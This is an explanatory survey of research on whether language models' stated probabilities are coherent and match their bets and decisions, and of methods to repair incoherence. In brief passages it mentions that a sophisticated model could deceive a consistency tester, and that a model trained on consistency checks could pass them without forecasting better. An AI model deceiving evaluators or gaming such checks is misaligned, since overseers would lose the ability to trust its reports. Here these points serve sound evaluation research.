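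A distorted report explains a bet against the event better than a revised belief does. If the model states 70% but acts on a probability of 55%, it should bet against the event when the market's probability is 60%. The model could reasonably revise its belief after seeing the market's probability, which is new information, but moving part of the way from 70% towards 60% would still favour betting on the event, and moving all the way would favour not betting.

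Pal and colleagues think two explanations contribute: the readouts may miss the quantity that guides the bets, and the model may have no fixed confidence at all. The direction of the bets had a correlation of about 90% between the two goals, so something consistent was guiding them. This fits the first explanation, but a simple habit, such as backing the market's favourite, would be just as consistent.

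In other tests, the models' choices were only moderately consistent with their confidence. The models could search for the answer to a trivia question, and most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low. For some combinations of model and readout, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. Better calibration did not reliably mean greater consistency. Verbalized probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.127, compared with 0.428 for first-token probabilities, but they matched the models' actions less well. That comparison is uneven because Pal and colleagues did not use both readouts in every test.

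An earlier version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested how models revise their probabilities after new evidence. The revised probabilities they stated differed from the correct revisions of their own starting probabilities by up to 30% on average.

A model's stated confidence can also contain information that the model doesn't use when it makes choices. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could decline to answer to avoid a penalty for mistakes, but they kept answering even when the penalty was high. Declining according to a rule based on their stated confidence would have avoided large losses.

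### Tests that do not assume what the model wants

Inferring a model's beliefs from its bets requires assuming that its goal is to win them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by testing two conditions that should hold for a wide range of goals, even if the model's choices are partly random.

One condition is that the stated probability includes all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the others, its decisions contain information that is missing from the stated probability. The other condition is that the model shifts towards actions that are better when the patient is ill as the stated probability rises.

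Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, and let the models defer a diagnosis. They tested four model set-ups on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. All 16 combinations failed the first condition. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. Only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, clearly failed the second condition.

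A model can fail the first condition without giving a false report. If it rounds 28% and 32% to 30% but decides on the unrounded values, its decisions will reflect the difference. Random variation in the stated number has the same effect. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both conditions would not prove the report true, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could deceive the tester.

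A model's actions can also match its stated beliefs when those beliefs are incoherent, that is, when they contradict each other. Yamin and colleagues tested the law of total probability across groups of patients. The language models usually broke this law by much more than a statistical model fitted to the true probabilities did, and models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one.

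### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single hidden number can predict many answers about the same case. The study used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Nine models answered 16 questions about every case, in separate prompts that let them reason first.

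Three of the questions ask how likely the event is, one as a number, one as a range and one as a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 ask for decisions. One directly asks for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 present four decision problems in three forms each. For example, the three forms of one problem may be an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, a statement that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, and a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. A model that only maximizes expected points should choose the same action in all three.

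For each case, the method estimates a hidden belief z between 0 and 1. The probability that the model says yes to decision j depends on z through

log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z),

where βⱼ is positive, so that a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z equal −αⱼ/βⱼ. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, for instance, this threshold is 20%. The model then screens 75% of patients for whom z is 30%, but only 16% of those for whom z is 10%.

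Smolin and Wilder fitted these parameters on one set of cases. On new cases, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They measured how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

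In the best models, a single stated probability captured most of this information, accounting for over 90% of the predictive performance above guessing. The share was much lower in weak models. For example, suppose z ranks 90% of pairs correctly when estimated from all the other answers, and 88% when estimated from the stated probability alone. Guessing would rank 50% correctly, so these scores are 40 and 38 points better, and the stated probability accounts for 38/40, or 95%, of the predictive performance.

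Weaker models often applied different thresholds to equivalent decisions. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the same action in another form, which Smolin and Wilder note could reflect risk aversion. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. A model can therefore give answers that seem to conflict by converting one underlying belief into answers in different ways. The same may be true of some of the bets Pal and colleagues observed.

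Stated probabilities could also predict decisions simply because every prompt about a patient contains the same facts. Even unrelated procedures would probably both rate a 70-year-old with diabetes as a higher risk than a healthy 30-year-old. To help rule this out, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 answer the questions after each of several passages of reasoning about the same case. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which passage preceded the question. The probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage, so the two share more than the facts of the case.

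Given this result, a model whose probabilities are incoherent across separate conversations may still be reporting its beliefs accurately. If its reasoning leads it to believe a statement with 60% probability in one conversation and 70% in another, it could accurately report 60% for the statement in the first and 30% for the negation in the second. The two beliefs would conflict with each other, though each could be coherent on its own.

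The study does not test whether z obeys the rules of probability. All 16 questions concern the same event, and none asks for the probability of its negation. The method also sets the scale of z by assuming that the stated probability equals z on average. If a model overstated every probability, the estimates of z would also be too high, and the error would show up only as unexpectedly high decision thresholds.

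### Separating the belief from the report

Suppose a model states 70% for an event and 50% for its negation. Each kind of comparison could help to locate the error if researchers applied it to both questions:

| Comparison | Evidence that the error is in the report | Evidence that the error is in the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | The internal probabilities are coherent without training that makes them so, and changing them changes the answers | The internal probabilities that drive the answers are incoherent too |
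| Bets and decisions | Choices about the event and its negation fit one probability, such as 60% | Choices follow both stated numbers |
| Many answers about one case | One hidden number predicts the answers about both, with a fixed distortion for each wording | The two sets of answers need separate hidden numbers |

In the betting version, a model that pays up to $0.60 for a contract on the event and $0.40 for one on its negation makes coherent choices even though its stated probabilities are incoherent. A model that pays $0.70 and $0.50 is open to a Dutch book, so its incoherence extends to its choices.

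A model's choices are imperfect evidence of its beliefs, because they are also responses to a worded prompt. If the word "not" distorts a stated probability, it may distort a bet on the same sentence. A better test would describe a decision without naming either the event or its negation. For example, the model could read the same news it had when it stated its probabilities, then choose between two shipping routes, only one of which passes Taiwan. If its choices matched a blockade risk of 35%, that would suggest the 88% it stated for "no blockade" misrepresented its belief.

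## Attempts to make the probabilities coherent

Researchers have tried to make models' probabilities coherent by correcting the answers afterwards, asking for them differently and training the models to be coherent. Some of these methods removed almost all the incoherence they targeted, but accuracy improved only slightly or inconsistently, which suggests that incoherence is not the only fault in the probabilities.

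### Correcting one forecast with another

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects another model's forecasts. It answers a question in three steps:

1. It generates the related questions for a consistency check, such as the negation of the original question.
2. It asks the base model for the probability of each.
3. It finds the coherent prices that give a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those answers, and returns the price for the original question.

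If the base model gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to "not A", these prices are about 0.45 and 0.55, so ArbitrageForecaster returns 0.45. In effect, it averages the log-odds of A that the two answers imply. The corrected pair gets a better total logarithmic score than the original pair whether or not A happens. But the user receives only the forecast for A, and if A happens, 0.45 is a worse forecast than 0.5.

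With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, Paleka and colleagues tried corrections for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. They applied the corrections in up to four rounds, each correcting the previous round's forecasts. Consistency improved on the checks they corrected for, and more with each round. The gain was largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. Correcting for both negation and paraphrase improved consistency on both. But the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The researchers call these runs preliminary because repeated correction requires many queries, with four rounds taking 16 for a check with two questions.

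The corrected forecaster can still be inconsistent on the check it uses. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster uses the second answer to correct the first to 0.55, and the third to correct the second to 0.65, so the two corrected answers are still ten percentage points apart.

If the wordings instead caused independent random errors, one round of correction would halve the typical gap, because each corrected answer averages two answers and the two corrected answers have one of these in common. Averaging alone could therefore explain much of the gain in consistency, but it would improve accuracy very little. When the random errors are typically four percentage points, averaging two answers lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.0008.

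### The nearest coherent set

A more general repair replaces a whole set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set, a step known as projection. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure the incoherence of stated probabilities q₁, …, qₙ as the smallest possible value of

d(p₁, q₁) + … + d(pₙ, qₙ),

where p₁, …, pₙ are coherent and d measures the difference between two probabilities, for example (p − q)². They prove that only one coherent set reaches this minimum. If two sets were equally near, their average would also be coherent, and it would be nearer than either because d curves upwards.

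They also cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues. If d matches the scoring rule, the nearest coherent set of probabilities scores better than the stated ones whatever happens, by at least the measured incoherence. For the Brier score, this follows from geometry. The coherent sets form a convex solid with the possible outcomes as its corners, and moving from a point outside the solid to the nearest point on its surface reduces the distance to every corner.

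The choice of d matters, as does using a projection at all. Here a model has given three election candidates probabilities that sum to 1.22:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Brier score if candidate 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Nearest by squared difference | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.027 |
| Nearest by logarithmic measure | 0.816 | 0.174 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
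| Divided by the total | 0.738 | 0.246 | 0.016 | 0.043 |

Dividing each probability by the total is the simplest repair, but it makes the score worse if the favourite wins. Choosing the closest coherent probabilities by squared difference gives the third candidate a probability of zero. Choosing them by the logarithmic measure lowers all three log-odds by the same amount and leaves that candidate with 1%.

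Even the guaranteed improvement applies only to the set of forecasts as a whole. With the squared difference, the repair lowers the forecast for candidate 1 from 90% to 80%. If that candidate wins, the squared error of that forecast rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but the total error still falls because the errors for the other two candidates fall by more.

Dragonevskiy tested projection on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using true and false statements about the real world. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of a statement and its negation. It fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases, but the whole test had only 412 statements, so the drop could be due to chance.

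Projection may help with negations by cancelling a bias towards "yes". If a model gives a true statement 80% and its negation 70%, both are above 50%, so the negation is wrongly classified as true. Projection subtracts 25 points from each, and the resulting 55% and 45% are both on the correct side of 50%. A correction for paraphrases would not remove this bias.

### Asking for several estimates at once

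Goldstein argues that a model becomes incoherent because it writes its single most probable answer instead of averaging the possible ones. Jhang tested a possible remedy, in which the model writes several weighted estimates and a program averages them. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen hiker and birdwatcher, then estimated the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one number, and when asked for five it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

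Jhang preregistered 45 tests across five model set-ups. Some compared the two formats, and others measured biases in the ordinary format. In 11 tests, an effect kept its direction after Jhang allowed for missing answers. Only one effect was clearly larger than the size Jhang had set as meaningful, and in that case the five-estimate format made the answers worse. After learning that an outcome had occurred, a model should give it a probability of 100%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell short by an average of 10.7 points more in the five-estimate format than in the ordinary one. The five-estimate format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's shortfall by 4.2 points. No test confirmed that the five-estimate format changed how far the probability of "A and B" exceeded that of B.

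A follow-up tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points on problems that require Bayes' rule and by 2.05 points on problems that describe groups by either their success rates or their failure rates. It also widened the gap between the answers to those two equivalent descriptions by 3.88 points. Whether the program then used the weights or took a plain average of the same estimates changed each figure by less than 0.07 points, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves.

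Another experiment used response scales smaller than 0 to 100. Models then repeated numbers from the prompt much less often, but their errors on the Bayesian problems grew.

### Repairs that help on only one measure

Matta and colleagues evaluate confidence with three groups of measures. Structural measures test whether confidence follows the rules of probability. Faithfulness measures test whether paraphrases receive the same confidence. Usefulness measures test calibration and whether right answers receive more confidence than wrong ones.

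Two of the structural measures use two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model's confidence in the final answer should equal its confidence in the director's name multiplied by its confidence in the birthplace given the director. Its confidence in the final answer also should not fall when the prompt supplies the director's name, but it did for 31% of questions with the readout that counts repeated answers.

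That figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model assigns nearly all its probability to three possible directors, all born in London. It can then assign a high probability to "London" without identifying which of them made the film. If the prompt then names a fourth person, about whom the model has little information, the probability of "London" should fall. The product rule test has the same weakness, because a wrong director may have been born in the right city.

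The researchers also compared these measures before and after three changes, using smaller samples of questions:

| Change | Calibration error | Average deviation from the product rule | Average difference between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B reasons step by step | 0.271 to 0.212 | 0.244 to 0.144 | 0.498 to 0.488 |
| Llama-3.1-70B receives further training on human feedback | 0.365 to 0.325 | 15% larger | not reported |
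| Six models give 16 answers per question instead of 4 | 0.436 to 0.339 | not reported | 0.438 to 0.508 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the deviation from the product rule by 41% but left the sensitivity to paraphrase almost unchanged. Matta and colleagues summarize these results as better calibration with unchanged structural violations, which does not account for the smaller deviation from the product rule.

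The training on human feedback improved calibration but made confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Right answers received more confidence than wrong ones in 59% of comparisons before the training and in only 50% afterward, the same as guessing. The 15% increase in the deviation from the product rule is weaker evidence. The standard errors for a related test imply that that test used at most about 40 questions per model, and with so few, a change of this size could be chance.

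With a single answer per question, the most common answer always has a share of 100%, so its share cannot differ between paraphrases. Sensitivity to wording is easier to detect in larger samples, so the larger difference between paraphrases with 16 answers does not mean that extra answers do harm.

### Early training experiments

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language in which each sentence ranks one of 200 items above or below another. Each model's training texts came from 15 simulated authors who were each consistent but disagreed with one another. The researchers then trained each model on its own output. The model continued texts that began with statements to which it assigned high probability, then learned to fill in the missing relation in the resulting sentences,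 mixed with some sentences from the original training texts.

This self-training made the models more coherent. Their credences depended less on the order in which a prompt listed its assumptions and followed the product rule more closely. Complementarity held from the start, but the readout almost guarantees it. "Above" and "below" can fill the same gap in a sentence, so their probabilities sum to 1 unless the model gives some probability to other words there.

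The models also broke a transitivity rule less often. The rule requires the credence that a is below c to be at least the product of the credences that a is below b and that b is below c. Betz and Richardson note that this is not a law of probability, and coherent credences can break it. Suppose three orders, from lowest to highest, are equally likely: a b c, b c a, and c a b. The chance that a is below b is 2/3, and so is the chance that b is below c. Their product is 4/9, but the chance that a is below c is only 1/3.

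Self-training did not improve results on a stricter test, which requires the model to have a credence of 1 in a statement that follows from the sentences before it. The experiment had no outcomes to predict, so it shows that training can increase coherence but not that training improves judgment.

### Agreement between what a model states and what it does

Different ways of measuring a model's probabilities can also disagree, as when the probability it writes differs from the frequency of its answers. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to remove this kind of disagreement. The model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with a chance of heads between 10% and 90%. The training data included this chance as a number for 50 of the coins and contained only sequences of flips for the rest.

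The model learned to produce flips at about the right rates, but it could not state the rates of coins for which it had seen only flips. Pres and colleagues then rewarded it for stating a number that made its own flips likely. If it produces 7 heads and 3 tails, for example, the reward for stating q is

7 ln q + 3 ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.7. They applied this reward to 40 coins and kept 10 aside. On those 10, the R² between the stated chances and the model's own flips, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true chances of the 40 coins reached 0.62.

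Here the repair did improve accuracy, because the flips contained information that the stated numbers lacked. It changed only the stated numbers and kept the flips as a fixed standard. If training adjusted both, they could converge on a wrong number. The method does not test whether a model's probabilities follow the rules of probability, and it would not transfer easily to forecasts. A model's flips reflect what it has learned about a coin, but how often it answers "yes" to a question about a blockade may depend on the sampling temperature and the wording.

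### Penalizing guaranteed profit

Andrews proposes adding to the training loss the profit that a bettor could guarantee by making a Dutch book against the model. This penalty can be computed without outcomes or human ratings. It raises the probabilities of events the bettor would bet on and lowers those of events the bettor would bet against. Andrews proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices, but emphasizes that a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs and goals, so these penalties cannot replace other training.

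Dragonevskiy tried such a penalty and gave a reason why ordinary training might not be enough. Suppose 60% of people who write about a claim in formal language accept it, but only 40% of those who write about it in informal language do. A perfect predictor of text should then give the claim a probability of 60% in formal language and 40% in informal language. More data would not remove the difference, because next-word prediction never compares the two answers.

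The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts, with a penalty when the probabilities of a statement and its negation did not sum to 1 or when two question formats gave different probabilities. The penalty nearly eliminated the incoherence between statements and their negations, but in two of the four runs the probabilities became uninformative. Some settled at 50%, while others became extreme and agreed with each other but no longer tracked the truth.

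Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty, the squared difference between the model's probability and the known truth. These are the averages over repeated training runs, with profits per unit staked:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and truth penalty | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from different formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
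| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | not reported | 84.8% |

Only the arbitrage penalty reduced the disagreement between formats. Part of the improvement on negations comes from the truth penalty, which trains the model directly on the right answers to negated statements.

Nearly all of the rise in accuracy came from training on facts, which left the model no more coherent than before. Removing the incoherence then added 1.6 points, less than the typical variation between runs. Even that gain might come from the truth penalty, which gave the model extra information about which statements were true.

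The improvement mostly carried over to a new way of writing "not". Another model, Phi-3.5-mini, was trained with a phrase meaning "it is not the case that" and tested with one meaning "it is false that". With the new phrase, the profit from negations was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a version trained without the penalties. With the phrase used in training, the profit was below 0.00001, so a small part of what the model had learned was specific to the wording.

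Larger models were less stable at first. With the same settings, one of four runs of Qwen2.5-7B became uninformative. None of four later runs with adjusted penalties did, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved.

### Passing the checks without better judgment

The arbitrage penalty is zero for every coherent set of answers, so it cannot favour the accurate ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a blockade of Taiwan 35% and its negation 88%. Suppose for illustration that the true risk is 20%. Training could remove the incoherence in several ways:

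| Blockade | No blockade | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 88% | 0.174 (before training) |
| 23.5% | 76.5% | 0.161 |
| 35% | 65% | 0.183 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

All three repaired pairs have a penalty of zero, but two of them are less accurate than the incoherent original. Training does not specifically favor the first repair, the projection, because training changes weights that affect many answers at once, and answering 50% to everything may be easier to learn.

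A model could also learn a rule about the form of the question. It could detect a negation, estimate the probability of the positive statement, and subtract the result from 100%. Its answers would then satisfy complementarity and be as accurate as its estimates for positive statements. This would help a user whose decision would otherwise depend on whether the question contains "not", but it would add no knowledge of the world.

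Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency may learn to score well on it without forecasting better. They suggest choosing checks at random or having an adversary look for questions on which the model is likely to be inconsistent. Dragonevskiy tested a simple adversary of this kind. It divided its stakes among eight bets, four that exploited real logical relations and four whose claimed relations were false, without being told which were which. It learned to place about 75% of its stakes on the real ones.

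Such an adversary makes it harder for a model to pass by learning a few fixed question forms. It still cannot penalize a model whose probabilities are coherent but wrong, because no bet is certain to win against that model. That error can be found only by checking the forecasts against outcomes, and the outcome of a forecast about 2035 will come too late to help with training.
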